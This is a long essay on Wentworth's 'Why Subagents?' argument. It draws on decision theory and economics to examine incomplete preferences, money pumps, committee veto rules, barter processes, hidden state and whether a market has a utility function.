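Kahneman and his colleagues explain the prices by loss aversion, meaning that losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases. If losing a mug counts about twice as much as gaining one, owners will ask about twice what buyers offer. Another of their experiments favors this explanation over inertia. Besides buyers and sellers, it included "choosers", who owned no mug and decided at each price whether to receive a mug or the money. Sellers and choosers faced the same two outcomes, a mug or some cash. The median seller asked $7.12, but the median chooser switched to the cash at $3.12, close to the median buyer's $2.87.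 Loss aversion predicts this gap between sellers and choosers, because choosers have no mug to lose, whereas inertia makes no prediction for choosers, since they have nothing to keep.

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler challenged the whole effect in 2005. They suspected that many subjects in earlier experiments had misunderstood how their stated prices would be turned into trades, and had asked high or bid low as they would when haggling. When Plott and Zeiler trained their subjects, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, the difference between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared. But Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden reported in 2011 that it persisted for lotteries under the same procedures, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Bewley's theory doesn't explain the lottery result either, because his agent's preferences have no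 gaps when the odds are known.

The two explanations also differ on what should happen as people gain experience. According to Mandler, refusals that come from preference gaps serve a person's interests, so there is no reason for them to fade. *Taste uncertainty and status quo effects in consumer choice* models loss-averse shoppers who don't know in advance how much they will enjoy a good. The model implies that some effects will fade as shoppers gain experience of the market. Its preferences contain no cycles, so a loss-averse shopper need not be easy to exploit with a money pump either.

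A person who refuses to switch may be showing neither a preference for what they have nor a veto on change. *Status quo bias in decision making* found a substantial bias in university staff's choices of health and retirement plans, but a default can carry information. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, point out that an employee who knows little about pensions may do well to keep the default contribution if the form's designers set it at what most employees choose.

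### Looking for gaps directly

A forced choice can't reveal that someone's preferences are incomplete. Bewley observes that a person who picks x over y either will or won't accept a small bribe to switch, and complete preferences could explain either response. To detect incompleteness, experimenters therefore have to let people do something other than choose.

*Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan 2005) describes an experiment in which Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer offered subjects a sure gain or a lottery with two equally likely gains. Subjects could commit themselves in a first session or postpone the choice to a second. Someone who is indifferent might postpone for no reason, so the experimenters added a small bonus for committing at once. Those who still postponed gave up the bonus to keep the choice open. The measured indecisiveness was significantly above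 zero and stayed about the same as the lotteries became riskier. This is good evidence against mere indifference, but some of these subjects may have expected to know what they preferred by the second session, and a gap in preferences that closes within days is a weaker challenge to utility functions than a permanent one.

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) offered people a bet with known odds, a bet with unknown odds, or a random draw between the two. Many chose the random draw across a range of known odds. This suggests that their preferences are incomplete, because someone with an ordinary expected-utility function can be indifferent between the bets at only one point in that range. But some people may like the draw itself, as a hedge against the unknown odds. The paper's subtitle, *Incomplete preferences and preferences for randomization*, includes both possibilities.

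Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked subjects more directly in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), by having them rank gambles and letting them decline to rank a pair. The experimenters used the rankings to estimate what each subject would want and paid her accordingly. About 40 per cent declined at least once, but few of them did so often. Subjects gave more inconsistent answers when they were forced to choose. They declined about as often when they knew the odds as when they didn't, which suggests that the gaps came more from unsettled tastes than from the unsettled beliefs in Bewley's theory.

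Elections provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2021) uses the fact that the order of names on Ohio ballots varies by precinct. Suppose 55 per cent of voters choose candidate A where her name comes first, and 48 per cent where it comes second. Voters who prefer A choose her in either case, so at most 48 per cent prefer her. By the same reasoning, at most 45 per cent prefer her only opponent, so at least 7 per cent prefer neither.

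Those percentages are invented, but the method comes from Beresteanu and Rigotti, who applied it to two 2018 Ohio Supreme Court races in which the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties. The order of names had a small but noticeable effect, and more than 20 per cent of voters in Lorain County left these races blank. The method can't distinguish a gap in preferences from exact indifference, a possibility they set aside as too unlikely to matter. Many voters may also have known nothing about the candidates.

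Bewley proposed a test of inertia. Subjects would see a photograph of a stranger and receive a series of bets on the stranger's age, each offered in exchange for the last bet they had accepted. If they had inertia, a single set of probabilities should justify every exchange. He recognized that the test had a problem, because the subjects would expect more offers and his main version of inertia applies only to unexpected ones.

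Together, these experiments are fair evidence that some people have preference gaps. They don't show that such people respond to a gap by keeping what they hold, which the safety proof relies on.

### Choosing a first pizza

Hobson's main objection was that an agent sometimes holds neither option and still has to choose. If it takes pepperoni when offered pepperoni or mushroom, but keeps mushroom once it has it, its behaviour depends on how we describe the situation. He asked "How close does it have to get to the mushroom" before it counts as having it.

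Wentworth replied that the agent's preferences don't determine the first choice, but something else about its internal structure does. Another commenter suggested habit or chance. Masatlioglu and Ok's agent uses her overall score. In Gerasimou's (2012) *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, an agent with no status quo can choose any option that beats something on the menu and isn't beaten by anything on it. From mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni, John and David would take pepperoni, because both prefer it to mushroom, while anchovy beats neither of the others. If the menu has only mushroom and anchovy, one version of his model allows either choice and another has the agent choose nothing. Choosing nothing differs from keeping what one has, because a person who can't decide between two insurance policies ends up uninsured if she owns neither but stays covered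 if she already owns one.

John and David can safely toss a coin for the first pizza, because both would rather have either pizza than none, and the veto rule protects them afterwards. Coin tosses become dangerous only if they keep tossing at every later offer. A trader might try to get them to do this by asking them to put their pizza back on the counter and choose again. But that would mean trading a pizza for a coin toss, and either of them can veto the trade if he might end up with something he likes less.

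This answer works only if everyone agrees on what the pair hold. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) mention that the reference option could naturally be either what was chosen at the previous stage or the bundle the agent owned at the start. Bewley instead uses what the agent was planning to do before the new offer appeared. Suppose John and David have ordered a mushroom pizza, and the kitchen offers to make anchovy instead. If they already hold what they ordered, John can veto the change. If they hold nothing until the pizza reaches the table, they must choose again, and anchovy has the higher summed utility. For a committee, a contract or a rule of procedure can settle this in advance, though John and David would want different rules. A single person usually has no such rule, so Hobson's question remains open for her.

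## How does the order of offers change where a committee ends up?

Once John and David have a pizza, the veto rule determines how they answer the next offer. Where they end up after several offers can still depend on the order of the offers. Suppose they have the plain cheese pizza, and a waiter makes three separate offers to replace their current pizza, one each for mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. He can make these offers in six orders.

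| Order of offers | Held after the first | Held after the second | Held after the third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni | Mushroom | Mushroom | Pepperoni |
| Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy | Pepperoni | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | Pepperoni | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni | Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy |
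| Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom | Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy |

John and David both prefer every topping to plain cheese, so they always accept the first offer. If the first offer is anchovy, David vetoes every later offer. If it is mushroom or pepperoni, John vetoes anchovy and they end up with pepperoni. Four of the six possible orders therefore end at pepperoni and two at anchovy.

### What the waiter can and can't do

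David prefers anchovy to pepperoni, and John prefers pepperoni to anchovy. A waiter who likes David can offer anchovy first, and one who likes John can offer pepperoni first. Either way, both diners end up better off than they were with cheese, and the waiter hasn't pumped any money out of them.

If the waiter must offer every pizza once, the pair always end with a maximal option, one that no other pizza on offer improves on for them. Suppose they refuse some pizza x while holding s, and finish with f. Every swap they made was an improvement, so f is at least as good as s for both. If x were an improvement on f, it would also have been an improvement on s, and they would have accepted it. So he doesn't need to repeat offers they have refused. The waiter can lead them to any maximal option that improves on cheese by offering it first. They accept it, then refuse every later offer because none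 is an improvement.

He has no power over the outcome when there is only one maximal option. If he also has to offer sausage, which both like best, all 24 orders end at sausage. He gains power if he can leave offers out. He can offer mushroom and then anchovy, never mention pepperoni, and leave them with a mushroom pizza that both would have exchanged for pepperoni.

Shuffling the offers isn't neutral either. With three offers in random order, the pair end up with anchovy only if it comes first, which has a one in three chance. If the waiter drops mushroom from the list, the chance rises to one in two, even though the pair never end up with mushroom.

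All this assumes that John and David decide on each offer without knowing which offers will follow. If they knew the list in advance, David might refuse the mushroom and wait for the anchovy.

### Barter works the same way

Economists have long studied a similar process in which people swap goods they own. Nobody accepts a swap that leaves her worse off, so each person has a veto over what happens to her own goods. Hirofumi Uzawa named this the Edgeworth process, after the economist Francis Edgeworth. In *On the stability of Edgeworth's barter process* (1989, first published in 1962), Uzawa recalls that Edgeworth showed with a diagram that the result depends on the path of the bartering as well as on what each person has at the start.

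The order of offers can change the outcome a lot. Suppose David has 9 slices of pizza and 1 drink, and John has 1 slice and 9 drinks. Each man's utility is his number of slices multiplied by his number of drinks, so both start at 9. Once each has as many slices as drinks, no trade can make both better off.

| Trade | David ends with | John ends with | Utilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David gives 6 slices for 2 drinks | 3 slices, 3 drinks | 7 slices, 7 drinks | 9 and 49 |
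| David gives 4 slices for 4 drinks | 5 slices, 5 drinks | 5 slices, 5 drinks | 25 and 25 |
| David gives 2 slices for 6 drinks | 7 slices, 7 drinks | 3 slices, 3 drinks | 49 and 9 |

The veto rule allows all three trades and everything in between. An early trade also rules out some later ones. If David first gives 3 slices for 1 drink, his utility rises to 12 and John's to 32. John would then veto the even split, because it would lower his utility to 25.

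Uzawa contrasts this with Léon Walras's process of *tâtonnement*, or groping. Traders call out provisional offers while prices adjust, and exchange nothing until supply equals demand for every good. The result then depends only on what people have at the start. Here the process gives the even split, with one drink costing one slice.

### Why barter stops at an efficient result

Negishi (1962), in *The Stability of a Competitive Economy*, states the rule of the Edgeworth process for any number of people and goods. If some exchange at current prices would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off, people trade, and while they do,

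dUᵢ/dt ≥ 0 for every person i, with dUᵢ/dt > 0 for at least one.

Otherwise nobody trades. The proof that this leads somewhere good uses the same sum of utilities, W, as the proof that a committee can't be money-pumped:

1. Every trade raises W.
2. W can't rise forever, because the total stock of goods is fixed and nobody can do better than own all of it.
3. So W approaches some limit.
4. If people could still make an improving trade at the limit, they would sooner or later make it, or one very like it, and W would pass its own limit. So there is no such trade.

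An allocation that leaves no such trade is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses.

Cassese and Pin (2024), in *Decentralized pure exchange processes on networks*, reduce the requirements on trading to three. Trade must neither create nor destroy goods, it must never lower anyone's utility, and somebody must trade whenever two people value the goods at different rates. They also need standard assumptions about tastes, such as that people always want more and prefer mixtures to extremes. They report a 1975 result by the mathematician Stephen Smale that the efficient allocations form a curve with two people, a surface shaped like a triangle with three, and so on. Many different outcomes are therefore efficient, and which one the group reaches depends on the path of trades.

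The last step of the proof relies most on extra assumptions. At some prices, nobody can make an improving trade until the prices change. According to Negishi, this happens only when everyone gets the most extra utility per dollar from the same good. Frank Hahn's proof assumes that demand for this good exceeds supply, so its price rises. The assumption holds if the utility a person gets from one good doesn't depend on how much she has of the others, but it can fail when goods are close substitutes.

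Ghosal and Porter (2010), in *Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamics with Decentralized Exchange*, study a version with separate offers, which is closer to the waiter's. Two people meet at random, and one proposes an exchange that would improve on what he has. The other accepts if she would be no worse off. With probability 1, repeated meetings lead toward an allocation that no *pair* can improve, provided that good proposals don't become too rare. For example, suppose the chance of proposing an acceptable trade is at most 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. These chances add up to at most 1/2, so it is quite possible that nobody ever trades, even if everyone would gain a lot.

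An allocation that no pair can improve may still be inefficient. If three diners each have one pizza and want only the pizza of the person on their left, no two of them can make a deal, though all three would gain by passing their pizzas to the right. Ghosal and Porter show that this can't happen if everyone has some of every good and utilities vary smoothly.

Fisher (1975), in *The Stability of General Equilibrium*, thinks this problem is serious for whole economies, because the only improving trade might be a complicated swap among millions of people who would first have to find each other. He reports David Schmeidler's proof that if an improving trade exists, there is one that involves no more people than there are goods, but an economy has a great many goods. Fisher also objects that the process doesn't let anyone consume anything until trading ends. People who consume along the way make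 mistakes they can't undo, so their utility may fall. Neither objection matters much for John and David, because every offer goes to both of them and they don't eat until the waiter has finished making offers.

The path depends on something other than the veto rule. In one version of Uzawa's model, the traders move toward the allocation with the highest sum of utilities, weighted by bargaining power, among those that fit everyone's budget and that nobody vetoes. Cassese and Pin instead assume that two traders always split the gain in utility equally, which would take David and John to five slices and five drinks each. They find that when only some people can trade with each other, the final allocation depends on the network of contacts. They also cite work by Sjur Flåm in which it depends on the order in which people meet. Someone who arranges introductions can therefore influence the final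 allocation, as the waiter can.

This path dependence would matter less if real markets worked as in Walras's model. Axtell (2005) argues that they can't, because the computation needed to find the model's equilibrium prices grows implausibly fast. He finds that decentralised exchange always settles, but where it settles depends on the path, and it redistributes wealth along the way.

### New York, Boston and hidden state

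John and David's answer to an offer depends only on which pizza they have, not on how they got it. *Why Subagents?* also considers agents whose choices depend on their history. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia. Someone who recorded only which city he was in would sometimes see him go from New York to Boston and sometimes from Boston to New York, and might conclude that his preferences are circular.

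Wentworth fixes this by splitting New York into two states, "New York (from DC)" and "New York (from Philadelphia)". Whenever an agent's later choices depend on how it reached a state, we split that state into one copy for each case, and repeat until the history no longer affects its choices. The extra information that distinguishes the copies is *hidden state*. We can then draw preference arrows between these full states and, if the arrows form no cycle, build a committee as before.

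Boston also has to be split in two. With only one Boston, arrows would run from New York (from Philadelphia) to Boston and on to New York (from DC), so the traveller would count as preferring one copy of New York to the other. With two Bostons, the arrows form two separate pieces and the copies of New York stay unranked. Wentworth holds that the agent can't have a preference between the copies because it never gets to choose between them. Someone in New York can accept a ticket to Boston, but nobody can offer him a change in how he got to New York.

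Another kind of hidden state in groups is who owns what. Wentworth's main example is the distribution of wealth in a market, but two people and a pizza are enough to show the idea. Suppose David owns a pepperoni pizza. He values pepperoni at $6 and anchovy at $8, while John values pepperoni at $12 and anchovy at $2.

David gives a trader his pepperoni pizza and $1 for an anchovy pizza. The trader then offers to return the pepperoni for the anchovy and another $1. David sells the anchovy to John for $9, and John accepts the trader's offer. Both men gain, because David has given up a pizza worth $6 to him and is $8 richer, and John has paid $10 in total for a pizza worth $12 to him. (They would have gained more if David had sold John the pepperoni at the start.) Together they have the same pizza they started with and $2 less, which looks like a money pump. But the trader can't do it again,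 because John now has the pizza he values most and David wouldn't pay enough to get it from him.

The hidden state here is who owns the pizza, and the pair can't simply choose it either, though for a different reason. David could give John the pizza for free, but he refuses because he would be worse off.

### Could hidden state excuse anything?

If we may split states whenever we like, we can also defend the job candidate who paid $60 to get back the contract he started with. If we label each contract with the number of swaps he has made, he moved from A-after-0 to C-after-1, B-after-2 and A-after-3, and never returned to the same full state. A one-member committee represents him perfectly if that member likes having made more swaps. Any sequence of choices passes this test, so the claim that a system without cycles behaves like a committee would rule out no behavior.

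In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader suggested that cyclic preferences are harmless if the agent can detect cycles, since it loses only a little in the first round. Wentworth replied that an agent whose detector stops it from cycling has no true cycles. Outsiders may see the same state repeat, but the detector's own state has changed, so the agent still counts as a committee.

Counting the candidate's list of contracts not to take back as part of the state lets us call him consistent, but it doesn't make him any better off. The list prevents endless losses, but he still pays to swap A for C and then C for B before he turns down A. He ends up with B and $40 less, although he prefers A to B.

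Another reader objected that the line between internal and external variables is arbitrary and depends on what we can observe. Wentworth answered that external variables are whatever someone could offer the system in a trade, whether or not we can observe them. The distribution of wealth is internal to a market even though we can largely observe it, because the market as a whole can't choose it. The radius of the moon isn't on offer today, but a market could choose it if someone found a way to change it. He also thought of internal variables as the gears that produce the decision, and expected a "self-referential mess" if a system had preferences about its own gears.

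Hidden state protects an agent only if outsiders can't reset it. If the dean could pay the candidate to tear up his list, the list would be something on offer, and the dean could start the circle again. But the distinction between internal state and what is on offer doesn't exclude the count of past swaps. Nobody can offer to change how many swaps the candidate has made, so the count qualifies as internal, and he still pays forever.

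The claim also requires that we specify the hidden variable in advance and that it have only finitely many possible values. Money must not be part of the variable, so that every member prefers more money to less whatever the variable's value. For example, three contracts and four possible hidden values make twelve full states, so a committee that pays a fee for every swap can make at most eleven swaps. A twelfth would return it to an earlier combination of contract and hidden value with less money, leaving every member worse off. If the hidden variable is a count that can grow without end, this argument gives no limit on the number of swaps.

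With this restriction, the claim can fail if the candidate remembers only the last contract he gave up and refuses only to take that one back. After swapping A for C and C for B, he remembers only C, so he accepts A. He then remembers only B, so he accepts C, and the cycle continues. His full states repeat, and no committee that values money would make his choices. If he remembers the last two contracts he gave up, he stops at B. Whether he behaves like a committee therefore depends on his memory, which we could check without watching him trade.

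Even a finite hidden variable can explain behavior poorly. A third reader described a diner who tires of each pizza as soon as she has it and then prefers any she hasn't tried. Wentworth agreed that a committee could represent her, with one full state for each combination of the pizza she has and the pizzas she has already tried. Five pizzas would require 80 states, and we would see her in only a few of them during any one meal. He thought it better to model her as learning what she likes.

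## Does a market as a whole have a utility function?

In a market, the most important hidden state is who owns what. People with different tastes buy different things, so when wealth passes from one person to another, total purchases change even if nobody's tastes do. Economists proved in the 1970s that, in general, no utility function over the totals can explain what a market buys at given prices. They had already proved that an efficient market outcome maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The two results are consistent because the weights depend on how wealth is distributed.

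### Two consistent shoppers, one inconsistent total

Suppose David and John buy drinks and slices of pizza. David always spends 90 per cent of his own money on slices and 10 per cent on drinks, and John does the reverse. Together they have $100 in both spring and autumn, but prices and each man's share of the money change over the summer.

| | Spring | Autumn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a slice, price of a drink | $2, $1 | $1, $2 |
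| David's money, John's money | $90, $10 | $10, $90 |
| David buys | 40.5 slices, 9 drinks | 9 slices, 0.5 drinks |
| John buys | 0.5 slices, 9 drinks | 9 slices, 40.5 drinks |
| Together they buy | 41 slices, 18 drinks | 18 slices, 41 drinks |
| Cost of the other season's total | $77 | $77 |

A single shopper who made both of these total purchases would have bought 41 slices and 18 drinks in spring, when the autumn bundle was $23 cheaper, and the autumn bundle in autumn, when the spring bundle was $23 cheaper. His choices would violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids choosing x when y is affordable and later choosing y when x is affordable. If he values money or food at all, no utility function can describe him, because each bundle would need a higher utility than the other.

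Each man's choices are consistent. David's autumn purchases would have cost only $18.50 in spring, so his spring choice shows that he prefers the spring bundle. He couldn't afford that bundle in autumn, when it would have cost $58.50 and he had $10. The same reasoning applies to John in reverse.

The inconsistency comes entirely from the change in who has the money. If David has a fraction s of the pair's money, together they spend a fraction 0.1 + 0.8s of it on slices. As long as David has 90 per cent, they spend 82 per cent on slices at any prices, like one shopper whose utility from X slices and Y drinks is X^0.82 × Y^0.18. When David has 10 per cent, they spend 18 per cent on slices, like a shopper with a different utility function.

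### The money pump index

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, put a number on this sort of inconsistency. They imagine an arbitrageur, a trader who looks for riskless profit, and ask how much he could extract from the shopper. If she bought x₁ at prices p₁ when x₂ cost $23 less, she must think that upgrading from x₂ to x₁ is worth at least $23. If she later did the reverse at prices p₂, the arbitrageur can charge her for the upgrade in both directions. The index divides his takings by what she spent:

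MPI = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂]

For David and John's totals, this is (23 + 23) / (100 + 100), or 23 per cent. Longer cycles use the same formula, with one term for each step.

Real households usually score much lower. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) reanalysed the grocery data that Echenique, Lee and Shum used, which cover 494 households over 26 weeks. The 396 households with at least one cycle in their purchases had an average index of about 6 per cent, and three quarters of them scored below 8 per cent. After allowing for errors in the data, Echenique, Lee and Shum couldn't reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational.

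Kader introduces a way to estimate the average over all of a household's cycles. A record of 25 purchases has more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten, too many to check individually. Kader puts the purchases in a random order, collects a limited set of cycles from that order, repeats this many times, and corrects for short cycles turning up more often than long ones. The estimates barely differ from those of the earlier shortcut, which left out cycles of more than four purchases.

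For a single shopper, the index measures a real fault. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) connects the money an arbitrageur can pump out of a consumer with how far the consumer falls short of maximising utility. For David and John, the 23 per cent measures how badly the two of them fit the model of a single shopper, and nobody has exploited them. To sell the pair both upgrades, an arbitrageur would need David to give John $80 between the sales, and John to give it back before the cycle could repeat. Neither man would give the money away. David did lose $80 over the summer, but John gained it, and no outsider earned anything.

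But if a government moved the $80 back and forth every season, David would pay to turn drinks into slices whenever he was rich, and John would pay to turn them back. The pair would lose money, just as they did when David decided alone on Mondays and John on Tuesdays. A market is safe from the pump only if nobody can move wealth around without the owners' consent.

### Prices can move the wealth by themselves

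Wealth can also shift without any transfer, because a change in prices makes the owners of some goods richer. Suppose David owns 35 slices and John owns 35 drinks, and each sells some of his own good to buy the other. This time David wants exactly three slices with every drink, and John wants exactly three drinks with every slice.

| | Slice $2, drink $1 | Slice $1, drink $2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
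| David's wealth, John's wealth | $70, $35 | $35, $70 |
| David wants | 30 slices, 10 drinks | 21 slices, 7 drinks |
| John wants | 7 slices, 21 drinks | 10 slices, 30 drinks |
| Together they want | 37 slices, 31 drinks | 31 slices, 37 drinks |
| Cost of the total | $105 | $105 |
| Cost of the other column's total | $99 | $99 |

The totals violate the weak axiom again, with an index of about 6 per cent. So two consistent people, taken together, can look about as irrational as the average household in Kader's sample.

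When slices become more expensive, David gets richer, and since he is the one who likes slices, total demand for them rises. Supply equals demand only when a slice and a drink cost the same. The rising demand also makes Walras's *tâtonnement*, in which a price goes up whenever demand exceeds supply, move prices away from that point. At $2 a slice, for example, the pair want 37 slices and have only 35, so the price rises further.

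### When one consumer can stand in for many

William Gorman worked out in 1953 when total demand depends only on total income, however people divide that income. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, state the condition in terms of Engel curves, which show how much of each good a person buys at different incomes when prices stay fixed. Everyone's Engel curves must be straight lines with the same slope. In symbols, person i with income y must buy

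Dᵢ(p, y) = aᵢ(p) + b(p)·y

where b is the same for everyone. Adding up over people then gives a total that depends only on the sum of their incomes.

In other words, everyone must spend an *extra* dollar in the same way, though people can still differ in their basic needs. If David always bought two drinks first and John always bought two slices first, but each then divided the rest of his money equally between slices and drinks, moving a dollar from David to John would not change the total number of slices and drinks bought. With the tastes in the spring and autumn example, moving a dollar from David to John shifts 80 cents of spending from slices to drinks.

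A weaker requirement is enough if each person's share of total income is fixed. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, mentions such a case, in which each person, at given prices, spends the same proportion of any income on each good. Tastes can then differ as much as we like. David and John meet this condition as long as David keeps exactly 90 per cent of the money. But people who own goods, shares or houses have incomes that change with prices, so real markets rarely meet it. Kirman thinks few economists would consider either set of assumptions plausible.

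### How little survives aggregation

If these conditions fail, we might still hope that total demand keeps most of the good behaviour of individual demand. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s that it need not. Their result concerns excess demand, which is what people want to buy minus what they already own. They assume finitely many consumers who each own some goods, always want more, and prefer mixtures to extremes. Kirman lists the three properties that total excess demand, Z(p), inherits from such people:

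- It changes continuously with prices.
- Its value at current prices is zero, p·Z(p) = 0, because people pay for what they buy by selling what they own.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that these are the only properties total excess demand must inherit. For any function with these three properties, and any minimum price above zero, however small, there is a set of ordinary consumers whose total excess demand equals that function whenever all prices are above the minimum. Some of these functions violate the weak axiom, and a market that behaves like one of them has no utility function of any form over its total purchases.

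The minimum price is a real restriction. Yves Balasko argued that what we know about demand when a good is nearly free rules out many of the functions, though Kirman doesn't think this affects the main point. A more important limit is that Debreu chose his consumers to fit the function, so his theorem proves that strange markets are possible without showing how common they are.

Assuming that people are alike doesn't guarantee that a market has a utility function. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that market demand can respond to prices in almost any way even when everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income. Differences between people may help more. According to Kirman, Werner Hildenbrand found that if each higher income class contains a smaller proportion of the population, demand for each good falls as its price rises. Jean-Michel Grandmont found that demand is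 similarly orderly when people's preferences are spread out enough. At the limit of Grandmont's method, the economy behaves exactly like a single consumer who resembles none of the people in it. So a large and varied market might have something close to a utility function, but economists would have to establish this from data about the people in it.

### Kirman's case against the representative agent

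Kirman concluded that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". He complained that economists who couldn't derive orderly total demand from individuals had simply assumed a single individual. He also argued that a representative agent can mislead even when one exists.

A representative investor, a single investor whose choices match the market's, may stop matching it as soon as conditions change. Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe studied a rule that limits how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The rule binds only some investors, so the investor who represented the market before the rule no longer does afterwards, and a forecast based on that investor would be wrong.

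The representative may also disagree with everyone it represents. In a 1984 example by Michael Jerison, two people have fixed shares of total income, and a representative agent reproduces their total purchases exactly. The representative prefers the total in situation *a* to the total in situation *b*, yet both people prefer what they get in *b*. This is possible because the representative ranks only totals, regardless of who gets what. The veto rule would move the pair from *a* to *b*, which would lower the utility function that predicts their purchases, so that function is not even a weak utility function for the pair. It describes how they respond to prices, but not which changes they would accept.

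Finally, when a model with a representative agent doesn't fit the data, we can't tell why. Individuals may not behave as the theory of consumption assumes, or each may behave that way while their total consumption does not. Kirman cites a model by Richard Clarida in which savers who differ only in age produce a pattern in total consumption that had puzzled economists who treated the population as one saver.

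### The weighted sum that every efficient market maximises

The case for a market utility function starts from a result Takashi Negishi published in 1960. A competitive equilibrium, where supply equals demand and no mutually improving trade remains, maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, provided each person gains less utility from each extra unit of consumption. Each person's weight is one divided by the utility they would get from an extra dollar.

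In spring, David's utility could be 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y, where x is his number of slices and y his number of drinks. He has $90, so an extra dollar adds 1/90 to his utility. John has $10, so an extra dollar adds 1/10 to his. Their weights are therefore 90 and 10. Moving a dollar's worth of food from one man to the other changes the weighted sum by 90/90 − 10/10, which is zero, so the sum is as high as it can be.

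For any totals X and Y, the highest weighted sum we can reach by dividing the food is 82 ln X + 18 ln Y, apart from a constant. This function predicts what the pair buy at any prices while David keeps his 90 per cent. In autumn the weights are 10 and 90, and the function becomes 18 ln X + 82 ln Y. David counts for nine times as much as John in spring because he has nine times as much money, not because of any judgement about fairness.

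*Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers and without Demand Aggregation* (Constantinides, 1982) used this idea to price assets. Suppose markets are complete, so people can buy a claim to a dollar in any possible future. They trade these claims until their weighted marginal utilities agree in every future. A single consumer whose utility function is the weighted sum of theirs would then be content to own everything at the same prices, so we can calculate asset prices from his preferences alone. Gorman's condition isn't needed, because the imaginary consumer only has to match prices at this equilibrium, not demand at every possible distribution of income.

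With complete markets, the weights also stay fixed as events unfold. If David's restaurant fails and John's does well, the two have already traded claims on that outcome, so the change in their fortunes is part of the plan they agreed to. But the weights depend on what each man owned at the start, so a different starting distribution would usually give different weights and prices.

Real markets don't offer insurance against everything. In a blog post, Cochrane (2023) gives job loss as an example of a risk that complete markets would cover. He adds that a representative agent's preferences resemble those of individuals only under much narrower conditions than complete markets. In *Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers*, Constantinides and Duffie (1996) model people who can't insure against lasting changes in their wages, and find that prices then depend on more than average consumption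 per person.

The Crooked Timber blog post *A snippet on representative agents* (2009) defends the single agent in another way. It argues that trade evens out differences between people, because in equilibrium everyone values goods "at the margin" in proportion to market prices. David and John do value goods this way. When a slice costs $2 and a drink $1, each man values one more slice at two drinks, whichever of them is rich. But this agreement is little help in predicting the pair's total purchases, which are 41 slices and 18 drinks if David has the $90, and 9 slices and 82 drinks if John has it.

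### One starting point, two markets

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argues that a financial market's portfolio depends on who holds the wealth after trading, even if prices end up the same.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* uses a market in peppers and mushrooms to illustrate this. The market accepts or refuses the same offer depending on who is rich. The example's numbers don't work because of an algebra error: the offer one trader is supposed to accept pays 2.5 peppers per mushroom, but a mushroom already sells for 3. A footnote notes that the example relies on unequal starting wealth and includes a request for a simple example that doesn't.

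Suppose David and John barter. David starts with 1 slice and 9 drinks, and John with 9 slices and 1 drink. Their tastes are the same as in spring and autumn. Either of the following trades makes both men better off and leaves them with nothing more to gain by trading.

| Trade | David then has | John then has | Both value a slice at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David gives 5.75 drinks for 8.75 slices | 9.75 slices, 3.25 drinks | 0.25 slices, 6.75 drinks | 3 drinks |
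| David gives 8.75 drinks for 5.75 slices | 6.75 slices, 0.25 drinks | 3.25 slices, 9.75 drinks | 1/3 of a drink |

Either way, the pair have 10 slices and 10 drinks in total. Suppose an outsider offers them one slice for one drink. David accepts after the first trade, but both men refuse after the second. If the outsider instead offers one drink for one slice, both refuse after the first trade, but John accepts after the second. No utility function over totals could produce these choices, because the totals are the same in both cases. The outsider also can't profit by moving the pair from one case to the other, since David would veto the loss.

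### Has economics proved Wentworth's claim?

One reader of *Why Subagents?* doubted that economists had shown what Wentworth said they had. The reader and Ryan Kidd had searched the literature and found only a paper that ruled out utility functions of a restricted form. A bounty for a more general result had also produced nothing. The reader thought Wentworth's version was an original result that was easy enough to show informally but that nobody had written down formally.

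Jackson and Yariv's theorem is a restricted result about whether an average of people's utilities can belong to the same family as the utilities themselves. Suppose two people share a reward, and their relative risk aversion, a standard measure of caution, is constant at 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. With equal weights, their average utility has a relative risk aversion of 0.5 when the reward is 1 unit and about 0.24 when it is 100, so it isn't constant as theirs is. When people consume separately, Jackson and Yariv find that a representative in their sense exists only if utility is a linear function of consumption. But the average in the shared-reward example is still a utility function, though with a shape that economists don't usually assume.

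The reader's doubt is therefore justified for Jackson and Yariv's theorem, but not for the literature as a whole. A violation of the weak axiom rules out every utility function over totals, whatever its shape, and the results of Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu imply that ordinary consumers can produce such violations. Their theorem doesn't cover everything Wentworth claimed, because it holds ownership fixed and compares what people would buy at different prices, whereas he was describing what happens to a market as trades redistribute wealth. The barter example shows that what he described can also happen. None of these results measures how far an actual stock market is from having a utility function.

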